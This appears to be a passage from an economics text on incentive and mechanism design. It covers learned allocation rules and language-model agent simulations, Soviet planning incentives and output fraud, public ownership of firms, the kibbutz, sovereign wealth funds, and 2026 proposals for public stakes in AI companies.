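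In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and other colleagues used a shared pool that could run dry. The rule hands out resources, and players choose how much to return, with interest, to refill the pool. This time the program maximized the players' total earnings. It learned to give out more when the pool was fuller and to temporarily give less to players who returned little. Players earned more in total than under the standard rules, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then wrote a similar but simpler rule that they could explain, and players liked it better.

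### Aims and admitted limits

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, set out the aims of this research. They want to find good rules where theorists cannot derive them. Neural networks have already designed auctions for several items that earn more than any previously known design, and have found ways to hand back more of the money that VCG payments collect without giving people a reason to lie. (They cannot always hand back all of it, because the theorem of Laffont and Green applies to rules found by computers too.)

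Most of the review's authors work at Google DeepMind. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a learned rule will withstand strategic users, and that someone could probably train a program to disrupt it. People who know their behaviour will become training data may also act differently to sway the result. For example, if a rich player stops contributing whenever the payout falls, the imitation players learn to do the same, and the program then learns to pay the rich more. The review describes the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage, with no rule ready for use on matters such as redistribution.

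### Populations of language-model agents

Recording thousands of people is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues simulated up to 100 workers with personalities based on American census data, and had another language model propose tax rates. Its taxes produced higher welfare than Saez's formula, though only by the simulation's own definition of welfare.

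How closely such agents resemble people depends on the task. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents predicted people's answers to a standard survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Agents have done worse in other tests. Yuan Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models on a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money, and win a bonus by asking for exactly one less than the other. Nearly all the models and methods they tried failed to reproduce the spread of human choices. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared people with their "digital twins" in 19 studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and the twins varied less than the people.

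Newer models may do better, but a test of incentives is seriously flawed if its agents vary too little. In the example of the office paying families by need, faking did harm only because some families were better at it. If all the agents in a test faked equally well, even the worst rule would look perfect.

### What learning leaves for people to decide

Machine learning can find rules that nobody had thought of, and it can account for some kinds of gaming in advance. It does not remove the incentive problem, because people still choose the goal, the data and when to retrain, and self-interested people have reason to influence each of those choices.

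With ten workers, the AI Economist produced different taxes depending on whether its goal was equality times output or a weighted average of the workers' welfare. A group that would lose under one goal therefore has a reason to lobby for the other. The goal can also be to win votes, as in the sharing game, where three poorer players could outvote one rich player. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained this way could favour a majority at a minority's expense.

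The choice of data determines whose behaviour shapes the rule. An agency that recruits its test players online will learn little about people who are rarely online, so the rule may work badly for them.

The timing of a refit can matter just as much. A family's net gain from faking in the earlier example is β²g/2, so cutting the weight from 1 to 0.33 at the first refit reduces that gain by about nine-tenths. Skilled fakers would therefore pay to postpone the refit, and the official who sets the date could sell them a delay.

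## State and collective ownership of firms

Taxes, price caps and scoring formulas influence a firm from outside. A government that owns the firm can instead tell its managers to aim at something other than profit. Lange's planning board would have done this for a whole economy, but most state firms have sold their products in ordinary markets, alongside private firms.

### An owner with wider aims

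Suppose a town has 100 households, and the amounts they would pay for electricity are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Supplying a household costs 2 and creates smoke that does harm worth 1. A private monopoly makes the most profit by charging 6 and selling to 40 households. An owner who counted the customers' gains and the harm from the smoke would charge 3 and serve 70. The extra 30 households value their electricity at 4.5 on average, and serving them costs 3 each including the smoke, so the town gains 45. The firm still makes a profit of 1 per household, which the town can share out equally.

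A regulator could get the same result from a private company with a smoke tax of 1 and a price cap of 3, but would have to know the company's costs, which the company has reason to overstate. A public owner can at least inspect the company's accounts, though it still depends on a manager who knows the plant better than any minister does. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, points out that if only the manager of a socialist monopoly knows its true costs, he can extract a rent much like a capitalist monopoly's profit. Having several independent suppliers may therefore matter as much under socialism as under capitalism.

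### Politicians as owners

The case for public ownership assumes that the people in charge share the wider aims. Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *Pervasive Shortages under Socialism*, assumed that ministry officials and managers pursue their own interests. They cannot keep a state firm's official profits, but they can take bribes. In the town, they could set the official price at 2 and supply only 40 households. Eighty households want electricity at that price, and the 40 keenest would each pay at least 6, so the officials can ask each of those 40 for a bribe of 4. The bribes come to 160, the same amount the private monopolist would have made, and the town gets no more electricity than before.

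Later research in Soviet archives did not support the prediction that officials would hold back output in this way. Soviet managers' careers depended on meeting output targets, which gave them a reason to produce more or to falsely report that they had.

Elected governments have their own aims too. A minister in charge of a state steelworks can order an unneeded plant in a marginal constituency to stay open. If the steelworks were private, the minister would have to offer a subsidy, which would appear in the budget, where opponents could attack it. In *The Politics of Market Socialism* (1994), Shleifer and Vishny argue that democratic socialism would be less efficient than democratic capitalism because governments control more resources under socialism.

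Bardhan and Roemer (1994), in *On the Workability of Market Socialism*, replied that a socialist country could take its firms out of the state's control, and that under a less narrow theory of the state, democratic socialism could do better than capitalism. Bardhan suggested, for example, that groups of firms own one another's shares under a bank's supervision. They are right that public ownership need not mean that ministers direct the firms, but politicians with the aims that Shleifer and Vishny describe would have to set up such a system and then leave it alone.

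### The price of a trustworthy manager

Even a public-spirited government has to deal with hidden action by the managers it hires. Myerson wanted a simple model of this problem because the Soviet Union's failure doesn't settle the debate between Lange and Mises, as someone can always propose a kind of socialism that nobody has tried.

Suppose a project costs 100, including the manager's ordinary pay, and returns 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the manager runs it well and 0.3 if he doesn't. Running it badly is worth 30 to him, perhaps because he can work less or divert supplies. In an egalitarian society he has little wealth, so he can pledge only 10, which he forfeits if the project fails.

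1. Run well, the project returns 160 on average, a surplus of 60. Run badly, it returns 60, and even with the manager's 30 this doesn't cover the cost.
2. Running it well raises the chance of success by one half. To outweigh the 30 he could get by misbehaving, success must therefore leave him at least 60 better off than failure.
3. Failure costs him 10, so success must earn him a bonus of 50.
4. If he behaves, he expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10 = 38. Society keeps the other 22.

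The state can avoid paying this rent of 38 by punishing failure, for example with a prison sentence that the manager dislikes as much as losing another 38. A bonus of 12 is then enough, and society keeps 52.4. The remaining 7.6 is pure loss, because one well-run project in five fails through bad luck and its manager still goes to prison. The bonus has to be high enough to make the job worth that risk.

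| Arrangement | Bonus for success | Manager's loss from failure | Manager expects | Society keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager with 10 to pledge | 50 | 10 | 38 | 22 |
| The same, with harsh penalties | 12 | 48 | 0 | 52.4 |
| Manager with 48 to pledge | 12 | 48 | 0 | 60 |
| Conscripted manager | 0 | 60 | −12 | 62 |

The state can keep the whole surplus by hiring a manager rich enough to pledge 48, but it then depends on there being rich people. It can also conscript a manager and threaten him without paying him for the risk. It then gets slightly more than 60, because it also confiscates his 10 whenever the project fails. A state that rejects both options, along with large rents, has to accept badly run projects or go without them. If the project cost 130, it would still be worth 30 to society, but the state would not build it because it would lose 8 after leaving the manager 38.

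Myerson concludes that a socialist society must accept inequality, coercion or inefficiency, and he thinks the model explains fairly well what went wrong in the Soviet Union. The model makes a weaker case against public ownership itself, because a private investor who hired the same manager, with as little wealth, would need to offer him the same bonus. In this model, capitalism's advantage is that some people have enough wealth to risk their own money, but a state firm in an unequal country could hire them too.

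In Myerson's companion model, socialism does better. The manager cannot affect the chance of success, but he alone knows whether it is 0.8 or 0.3. A good project, with the 0.8 chance, has an expected profit of 60, and a bad one has an expected loss of 40. Suppose competing lenders offer terms on which they would break even if only managers with good projects applied. A borrower repays 122.5 if the project succeeds and forfeits his 10 if it fails. A manager with a bad project then expects to gain 0.3 × 77.5 − 0.7 × 10 = 16.25, so he borrows as well, and the lenders lose money.

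A state that is the only lender can pay managers a flat wage, which leaves them no reason to lie. To give them a positive reason to be honest, it can pay them 1 for each recommended project that succeeds and charge them 1 for each that fails. A manager then expects to gain 0.6 by recommending a good project and to lose 0.4 by recommending a bad one.

This advantage disappears if managers must also work hard and the state can't observe their effort, because the state must then bring back the bonus of 50. An incompetent manager, who has a 0.3 chance of success whatever he does, would expect 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 10 = 8 from taking the job, so he would claim to be competent. Myerson therefore suggests that hidden action is the more basic of the two problems.

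### Paying for honest targets

A Soviet factory manager who got a bonus for beating his target had a strong incentive to ask for a low one. Planners could have dropped targets and paid managers according to output, but they needed to know in advance how much steel each factory would deliver because other factories depended on it.

A reform that began in 1971 tried to make it profitable to name an honest target. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), reduced it to a formula. The planners announce a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The factory may then declare a different target, and three rates determine what it finally gets. Suppose the tentative target is 100 tonnes, with a bonus of 1,000 roubles, and the rates are as follows:

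- each tonne the factory adds to its declared target adds 10 roubles to the bonus (β);
- each tonne it makes beyond the declared target adds 7 (α);
- each tonne by which it falls short of the declared target costs 13 (γ).

A factory that can make 120 tonnes gets 1,200 roubles if it declares 120. If it declares 100 and then makes 120, it gets 1,140. If it declares 140, it also gets 1,140, because the penalty for falling 20 tonnes short is larger than the reward for declaring 20 tonnes more. The factory earns the most by declaring what it can actually make whenever α < β < γ. The official rules required gaps of at least 30 per cent between the rates, which the rates in this example just satisfy.

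When the manager isn't sure how much he can produce, his best target is one he will meet with probability (γ − β)/(γ − α), which is one half at these rates. Raising the penalty to 28 roubles a tonne would increase that probability to six in seven. Weitzman recommended higher penalties for raw materials and basic parts, where a shortfall at one factory would stop work at many others, but he saw no sign that Soviet planners had worked out what the rates should be.

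Soviet theorists were also studying the problem in general terms. Novikov describes how Vladimir Burkov and his colleagues in Moscow developed their own theory of honest planning from 1969. In the 1980s they and a group in Kazakhstan applied some of its rules in non-ferrous metal plants. At first, Burkov's group and Western mechanism designers did not cite each other.

### Punished for a good year

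The bonus formula rewards honesty within a single plan. But planners tended to base the next target on the last result, a practice economists call the ratchet. Suppose they keep the basic bonus at 1,000 roubles but raise the tentative target to whatever the factory made the year before. An honest factory that can make 120 tonnes gets 1,200 roubles in the first year and 1,000 in each of the next four, or 5,200 in all. If it instead declares and makes 100 tonnes for four years, and 120 only in the fifth, it also gets 5,200. The factory does less work for the same total bonus, and the state loses 80 tonnes.

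The designers of the 1971 reform knew about this and meant to fix the tentative targets and rates for five years at a time. The honest factory would then get 6,000 roubles, so hiding its capacity would cost it 800. Weitzman judged that this made the problem much less acute but didn't remove it, since a new plan would eventually come. He also noted that vague provisions let planners reassign targets in extraordinary situations, and that the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between factories. Any manager who expected such changes still had to weigh better results now against harder targets later. Weitzman went on to analyse this choice in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980).

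Private employers who pay by results have the same temptation to raise the standard once they see what workers can do. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which people held back a good deal of output when they had no other employer to turn to. This almost disappeared when firms and workers could compete, whether the market favoured firms or workers. With competition, a worker can move to another firm if her employer raises the standard. A Soviet manager could move to another ministry but would still be working for the state.

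### Meeting the plan on paper

The formula also assumes that planners can see what a factory has made. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) uses court and Communist Party records from 1943 to 1962, before the reform, to study managers who reported output that did not exist. A director who missed the monthly plan by 1 per cent typically lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his salary. The false output averaged 25 per cent of the plan in cases that reached the courts and 22 per cent in those the Party investigated. These were probably the more serious cases, and Harrison infers that petty fraud was vastly more common than the records show.

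A factory's customers would notice if its goods didn't arrive, so most frauds needed accomplices. In November 1960, officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine had to deliver potatoes that they didn't have. The state purchasing office "bought" 2,000 tonnes from local farms at 340 roubles a tonne and certified to them that the potatoes were in storage until spring. In spring there were no potatoes, so the farms bought them back on paper at the retail price of 700 roubles a tonne. The records showed that the farms had met their plan and the purchasing office had made its sales. But the farms had lost 720,000 roubles, and the industrial towns waiting for the potatoes never received them.

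In the cases where Harrison could find the figure, managers who lied about output hardly ever claimed to have exceeded the plan by much. The median claim was 100.9 per cent of the plan. They gave up generous rewards for exceeding the target, presumably because claiming a much higher output would have raised their next target.

The state sometimes punished false accounting severely. In a campaign that began in 1946, courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people tried and sentenced four to death. At other times, four out of five Party investigations led to nothing worse than a transfer to another job. Experienced managers were scarce, and the regional officials who should have exposed the false accounts shared the credit for a successful plan. Harrison adds that the plan itself could be mistaken. When Nikita Khrushchev demanded that the country more than double its meat deliveries within a few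 years, the leaders of Riazan province promised impossible amounts. They slaughtered breeding stock, counted the same meat more than once and reported success. Harrison argues that consumers would have been worse off in the long run if Riazan had met its promises honestly, by slaughtering even more animals.

### Losses that someone else covers

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that socialist firms that lost money rarely closed. The state gave them subsidies, cheap loans or tax relief, or let them charge higher prices. Kornai said such firms had a soft budget constraint, meaning they expected someone else to cover their losses.

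In Myerson's first model, the prospect of a rescue is enough to spoil the manager's incentives. Without that prospect, a bonus of 50 is just enough to keep him honest. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the state will rescue a failed project and pay him as though it had succeeded, good behaviour is worth 27 to him on average, which is less than the 30 he still gets from misbehaving.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) that even a lender who cares only about getting value for money can end up funding bad projects, so weak or corrupt ministers are not the only possible cause. Suppose a project costs 100 to start, turns out to need another 100, and is worth 130 when finished. It loses 70 overall, but once the first 100 is spent, another 100 buys something worth 130, so a sensible lender pays. Managers who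 like to see their projects completed know this and propose bad ones. They would not do so if the lender could credibly threaten to stop funding them.

Small lenders can make that threat more easily. Suppose the first bank has no money left and needs a second bank to pay for the rest of a project. The project's final value depends on how well the first bank supervises it, which the second bank cannot see. The second bank will take most of the proceeds, so the first has less reason to supervise, and the finished project is worth perhaps only 90. Nobody will pay 100 to finish it, so managers don't propose such projects. But these banks also turn away some slow projects that would have been worth the wait.

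Private ownership doesn't guarantee a hard budget, because governments rescue private firms too. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) includes bank bailouts in market economies among its examples. Similarly, a government that sells its railway but cannot let the trains stop still has to cover the railway's losses, even though it no longer receives the profits.

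### State and private firms compared

On average, private firms do better than state firms in the same industry, but researchers have trouble showing that ownership is the reason. Governments often order state firms to serve remote villages or keep people employed, and they tend to sell their more attractive firms first.

Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes studied 218 Mexican companies that the government sold between 1983 and 1991. The companies' operating profit rose by 24 percentage points as a share of sales. They attributed about 10 per cent of that increase to higher prices and 33 per cent to savings from laying off workers, which are gains to the owners that were losses to customers and workers. They attributed the other 57 per cent to higher productivity.

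David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy estimated in 2006 that privatization raised the productivity of manufacturing firms by about 15 per cent in Romania, 8 per cent in Hungary and 2 per cent in Ukraine, and lowered it by 3 per cent in Russia. Productivity rose much more under foreign buyers than under domestic ones. Privatization evidently helps much less if the new owners are no better at running a factory than the old ones, or make more money by stripping its assets.

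Competition may matter as much as ownership. Canada long had two national railways, one public and one private, competing for the same traffic. Douglas Caves and Laurits Christensen found in 1980 that the public railway was no less efficient than the private one. State firms can also improve without being privatized. According to *Short-Run Incentives and Myopic Behavior*, several studies found that productivity rose sharply when Chinese state enterprises introduced bonuses in the 1980s, but those studies had not tested whether the gains lasted.

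Profit and productivity are also poor measures where the buyer cannot easily see quality. Oliver Hart, Shleifer and Vishny studied this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), using prisons as their main example. A government can hire a company to run a prison, but no contract can describe every way of treating prisoners well or badly. Suppose the manager could save 10 a year by hiring cheaper, less trained guards, and the extra violence would do harm worth 15. A private contractor would make the change because he keeps the 10, while a public manager would not, because he needs the government's approval and keeps little of the saving.

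The same weak incentive is a drawback when the saving is harmless. If better scheduling would save 10 and hurt nobody, the contractor will do it, but the public manager may not. The public manager also has less reason to think of improvements, such as a new training course for prisoners. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude that public provision is better when cutting costs can do serious damage that a contract cannot prevent, and when innovation matters little. Private provision is better when contracts or competition can protect quality. It is also better when politicians use public jobs to reward supporters, unless they would also take bribes for awarding the contracts.

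Their argument makes the low-powered incentives of state employees look better. Soviet managers had powerful incentives to reach a measured target, and they delivered flats without roofs or plumbing. Harrison found that officials in Cheliabinsk had accepted such flats as finished in 1960. A salaried building inspector with no bonus at stake might have rejected them.

### The kibbutz

Members of Israeli kibbutzim owned their farms and factories together, and for most of the twentieth century they shared the income equally, whatever work they did. Nobody forced them to join or stay. The economist Ran Abramitzky studied how these communities lasted so long in *The Limits of Equality* (2008) and *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018).

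Equal sharing gives people little financial reason to work. In a kibbutz of 500, a member whose extra effort brings in 1,000 shekels gets 2 of them. Yet Abramitzky found that shirking was less of a problem than this suggests. Members worked, ate and raised children together, so they could see who was lazy, and a bad reputation was hard to escape. Many also believed in what they were doing, particularly in the founding generation. Living so closely makes hidden action less of a problem, but this depends on communities of a few hundred people.

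Keeping the most productive members was harder. Suppose half the members could earn 150 a year outside and the other half 50, and each gets 100 from equal sharing. Someone who doesn't yet know which group she will be in may welcome this as insurance, but if she turns out to be a high earner, she can gain by leaving. The kibbutz's property helped keep such members because they could not take a share of it with them. If the houses, fields and factories are worth 60 a year to each member, a high earner gets 160 by staying and 150 by leaving. If they are worth only 30, she leaves unless the kibbutz pays its high earners 20 more and the others 20 less.

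Abramitzky found this pattern in the records. Members with more education and better-paid skills were more likely to leave, and people with poor earning prospects were keener to join, so kibbutzim screened applicants carefully. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily by the mid-1980s, when a jump in interest rates left them with debts they couldn't pay. The government and the banks eventually wrote off part of the debt, so the kibbutzim had a soft budget constraint too. Living standards fell, members left, and from the late 1990s most kibbutzim began to pay members according to their earnings. Richer kibbutzim, where members had more to lose by leaving, were more likely to keep equal sharing.

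The change in pay also affected pupils who had not started work. Abramitzky and Victor Lavy compared teenagers in kibbutzim that changed early with those in kibbutzim that changed later. Pupils did better in their final exams once more schooling could lead to higher pay in their kibbutz, and the improvement was larger among those whose parents had less education.

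## Public funds that own shares and pay dividends

A government can own parts of many companies without running them by setting up a sovereign wealth fund, which buys small holdings alongside private investors. The government either spends the returns or pays every citizen an equal share, known as a social dividend. Unlike the minister in charge of a state steelworks, a fund with 1 per cent of the votes cannot order a company to keep an unneeded plant open. The company's managers still have to consider their competitors, the share price and other owners who want a profit.

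Somebody still has to choose the fund's investments, vote its shares and decide how much to pay out. A politician with influence over those decisions could have the fund buy a friend's failing company, use its votes to save jobs in a marginal constituency, or send out large cheques before an election.

### Norway's fund

Norway set up its oil fund in 1990. It now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). The finance ministry sets a benchmark portfolio of foreign shares and bonds, and a unit of the central bank must stay close to it. The fund cannot invest in Norway, so ministers can't use it to rescue a firm at home, and it generally cannot hold more than 10 per cent of a company's votes.

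The returns go into the ordinary budget. Under a 2001 rule, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated this at 4 per cent of the fund's value a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. On $390,000 per citizen, 3 per cent is about $11,700 a year. The rule is a political agreement that governments can relax in a recession. They have found it fairly easy to follow because the fund has grown so quickly that 3 per cent usually allows more spending than the year before, but a long fall in share prices would make it harder.

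The central bank announces its votes five days before each company's annual meeting. In 2025 it voted against a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk at Tesla, but shareholders approved it.

An ethics council also recommends excluding certain companies, such as those that make tobacco or parts for nuclear weapons, and the central bank's board decides. In August 2025 the fund excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar over the use of its bulldozers in the Palestinian territories, and the US government objected. In November, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell the largest technology companies. The policy had cost the fund relatively little while it applied only to a small part of the market.

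### Alaska's dividend

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. The governor at the time, Jay Hammond, wanted residents to have a personal reason to guard the fund against wasteful politicians, so from 1982 the state paid each of them a yearly dividend. The formula has three steps:

1. Add up the fund's realized income over five years.
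2. Take 21 per cent of the total.
3. Divide half of that among the eligible residents.

If the fund earns $4 billion a year, the five-year total is $20 billion, and $2.1 billion goes to dividends. Each of 600,000 residents gets $3,500.

In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for dividends, cutting the dividend to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators must approve the dividend annually like any other spending, so the dividend formula in state law doesn't bind them. A 2018 law limited what the state can take from the fund each year to about 5 per cent of its average value, but it did not repeal the old dividend formula.

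On an average value of $80 billion, the state can take $4 billion for both dividends and public services. The old formula would give residents $2.1 billion of this, while a $1,000 dividend takes only $600 million. Legislators fight over the difference every year. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that cites Alaska as a model.

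Hammond was right that people would defend their dividend, but they defend it against spending on schools as well as against wasteful spending. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay the full dividend. The cheques don't seem to reduce overall employment. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall, although part-time work increased.

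### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Norway and Alaska started with oil money that already belonged to the public. In the 1970s, Sweden's main trade union federation wanted to build collective ownership from company profits instead. It had held down pay at the most profitable firms so that similar jobs would pay similar wages everywhere, which left those firms' owners with larger profits. The federation's economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that every sizeable company issue new shares each year, worth 20 per cent of its profits, to funds controlled by the unions.

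If a company's yearly profit were 10 per cent of its value, it would give the funds new shares worth 2 per cent of its value each year. Each issue would divide the other owners' fraction of the company by 1.02, so the funds would own half after 35 years.

Union officials would have voted these shares, so they would eventually have represented both owners and workers in wage negotiations. Business owners organized a protest march of tens of thousands of people in Stockholm in October 1983. The law parliament passed that year was much weaker than Meidner's original plan. It created five regional funds, which bought shares on the stock market with money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll tax. No fund could hold more than 8 per cent of a company's votes. A centre-right government elected in 1991 abolished the funds, long before they could have controlled many large firms. Nobody therefore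 knows how companies would have performed under the original plan, but it clearly gave their owners decades to organize against it.

### Theft at 1MDB

Malaysia's prime minister, Najib Razak, set up the state fund 1MDB in 2009. He was also finance minister and chaired the fund's board of advisers, so he controlled the fund he should have supervised.

1MDB borrowed most of its money. In its first large deal, it was supposed to put $1 billion into an oil venture, but $700 million of that went to a company controlled by Jho Low, a financier close to Najib. The fund's managers told its board that this money repaid a loan. Goldman Sachs later raised $6.5 billion for 1MDB by selling bonds, earning about $600 million in fees, and the conspirators took much of the bond money too. American prosecutors put the total theft at more than $4.5 billion and traced $681 million to Najib's own account.

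The fund changed auditors twice, and Najib dismissed the attorney general in 2015 during the investigation. He lost power only when voters removed him in 2018, and courts have since convicted him in two trials. Norway's fund is harder to rob in this way because one body sets the investment policy, another carries it out, and the public can look up every holding.

### Shares that nobody can sell for cash

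A government could also give shares directly to citizens, but poorer people would probably sell theirs, and a few rich buyers would end up with most of them. The economist John Roemer designed a plan to prevent this in *A Future for Socialism* (1994):

1. Every adult receives the same number of coupons, which buy only shares in large companies or in mutual funds that hold them.
2. People can exchange shares for other shares at prices in coupons, but cannot sell them for money or give them away.
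3. Shareholders receive dividends in ordinary money.
4. When people die, their shares go back to the treasury, which issues coupons to new adults.
5. A company that issues new shares can trade the coupons it receives for investment money from the treasury. It borrows the rest from banks, which monitor its managers.

Share prices in coupons still rise and fall, so they show what investors think of each company's managers.

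Roemer expected equal ownership to improve politics as well as incomes. Suppose a factory could earn an extra 1,000 by dumping waste that does 15 of harm to each of a town's 100 residents. If the residents own equal shares, each would gain 10 and lose 15, so nobody would want the dumping. If five residents own 80 per cent of the factory in equal shares, each would gain 160 and lose 15, so those five would have good reason to spend money persuading the council to allow it.

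The ban on cash sales creates its own problems. Suppose a share pays 10 a year and would sell for 100 in an ordinary market. In that market, an owner with five years to live would be happy for the company to invest for the long term, because he could still sell his share for 100. Under Roemer's plan, he could collect only 50 in dividends before he died. He would do better with a company that sold off its machines and paid him 100 now. Older people would therefore move their coupons into companies that were running down their assets, and a regulator would have to stop those companies from paying out too much.

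People who need cash could also get around the ban by privately signing over their future dividends. Since no citizen owns enough of a company to make watching its managers worthwhile, the plan depends heavily on the banks to do it. If the state protects the banks from losses, the soft budget constraint returns.

No country has tried Roemer's plan. The closest large experiment was in Czechoslovakia and then the Czech Republic, where in the early 1990s the government sold citizens cheap vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people handed their vouchers to investment funds, and some fund managers stripped the companies of their assets. Owners could sell these shares for cash, so the experiment did not test Roemer's ban on such sales, but it shows that it can be easy to rob a large number of small owners.

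### American plans for AI companies

In 2026 several Americans proposed public ownership of shares in AI companies. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* gives the main argument that if machines do more of the work, more of the income will go to the people who own them. A fund limited to AI shares would be riskier than Norway's, but it would pay out most when AI companies were doing well, which may be when many people had lost their jobs.

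Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan on 18 June. His bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, including chip makers and data-centre operators. Each would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and a founder with 60 per cent of the votes would be left with 30 per cent. Firms that also do other business would have to separate the AI part within 90 days.

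The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that paying out 5 per cent of the proposed fund each year could provide more than $1,000 for every American. Congress would decide how to divide the money between direct payments to people and services such as health care and housing.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors. The president would pick the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. They could not own AI shares, and they could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. They would have to publish their votes every quarter. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove officials with similar protection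 while their lawsuits continued.

The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could pursue these goals even when doing so reduced profit, and nobody could sue them for it. Managers would then face much less market pressure than they do under Norway's fund. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block the other shareholders but not overrule them.

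The source of the cash is also unclear. Many AI companies reinvest their earnings, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expected no normal dividends "for a very long time" (quoted in Mueller 2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*). The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to make the payout, but the commission would have to sell some or push the companies to pay dividends unless Congress found the money elsewhere.

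If AI companies lost value, people's payments would shrink, even though the government would have paid nothing for the shares. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. If the whole fund lost a quarter of its value, the payment would drop from about $1,030 to $770. Alaska smooths such falls by averaging over five years, but the bill averages over only one.

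Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still tax companies that moved their legal home abroad but were managed from the United States. However, a founder could start the next company in another country to avoid having to hand over half its shares once it succeeded.

OpenAI has proposed something much smaller. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a public wealth fund that would pay returns directly to citizens, one of a set of ideas it describes as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the Financial Times reported in July that the company had discussed donating between 1 and 5 per cent of its shares to the government. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, puts the company's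 value at $850 billion, so a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.5 billion. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give each American about $6.

President Trump said in June that the public could receive "pieces" of AI companies and become a partner in them. Mueller reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put shares in these companies into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. In practice, the administration has acquired shares one company at a time. By December it had stakes in 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. No agency publishes an official list, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*.

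None of these plans had produced a public fund by early December 2026. BillTrack50 (2026) lists only one sponsor for Sanders's bill, which went to the Senate Finance Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so a new version may get a hearing, but Trump could veto it. OpenAI's talks had not led to a deal. Trump said on 24 November that he had considered having the government own part of the chip maker Nvidia, but EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) reports that he had not raised the idea with the company and nobody had disclosed a price, size or date.

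### Owning companies and regulating them

A government that owns shares in the companies it regulates loses money when its rules reduce their profits. Zuckerman warns that an AI fund may protect the companies from regulation and competition. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, see an opportunity, because ownership could give the public a say in how a few companies are changing work and public debate.

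The larger the government's stake in a company, the more tempted officials are to regulate it leniently. Suppose a safety rule would reduce an AI company's profit by 100 and prevent harm worth 150. Officials who counted all of the harm would adopt the rule even if the government owned the whole company, because the government would lose at most 100. But some of the harm may fall on foreigners or come after the next election. If officials therefore count only 45 of it, they would reject the rule when the government owns more than 45% of the company, because its share of the lost profit would exceed the harm they count.

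| Government's stake | Lost tax (21% of profit) | Lost return on shares | Total loss | Do officials adopt the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 0 | 21 | Yes |
| 5% | 21 | 4 | 25 | Yes |
| 50% | 21 | 40 | 61 | No |

A government that owns 5 per cent of a company gains few votes and little financial interest beyond what it already has through taxes. With 50 per cent, it is much more tempted to put profit ahead of safety, but it also has enough votes to demand that the company act more safely. Whether the public gains from a large stake therefore depends on who casts those votes and what they care about.

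Some evidence suggests that regulators are more lenient with public owners. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned American power plants and water utilities broke environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized. Most of these were local bodies under full public ownership, so the result may not apply to a company that also has private shareholders.

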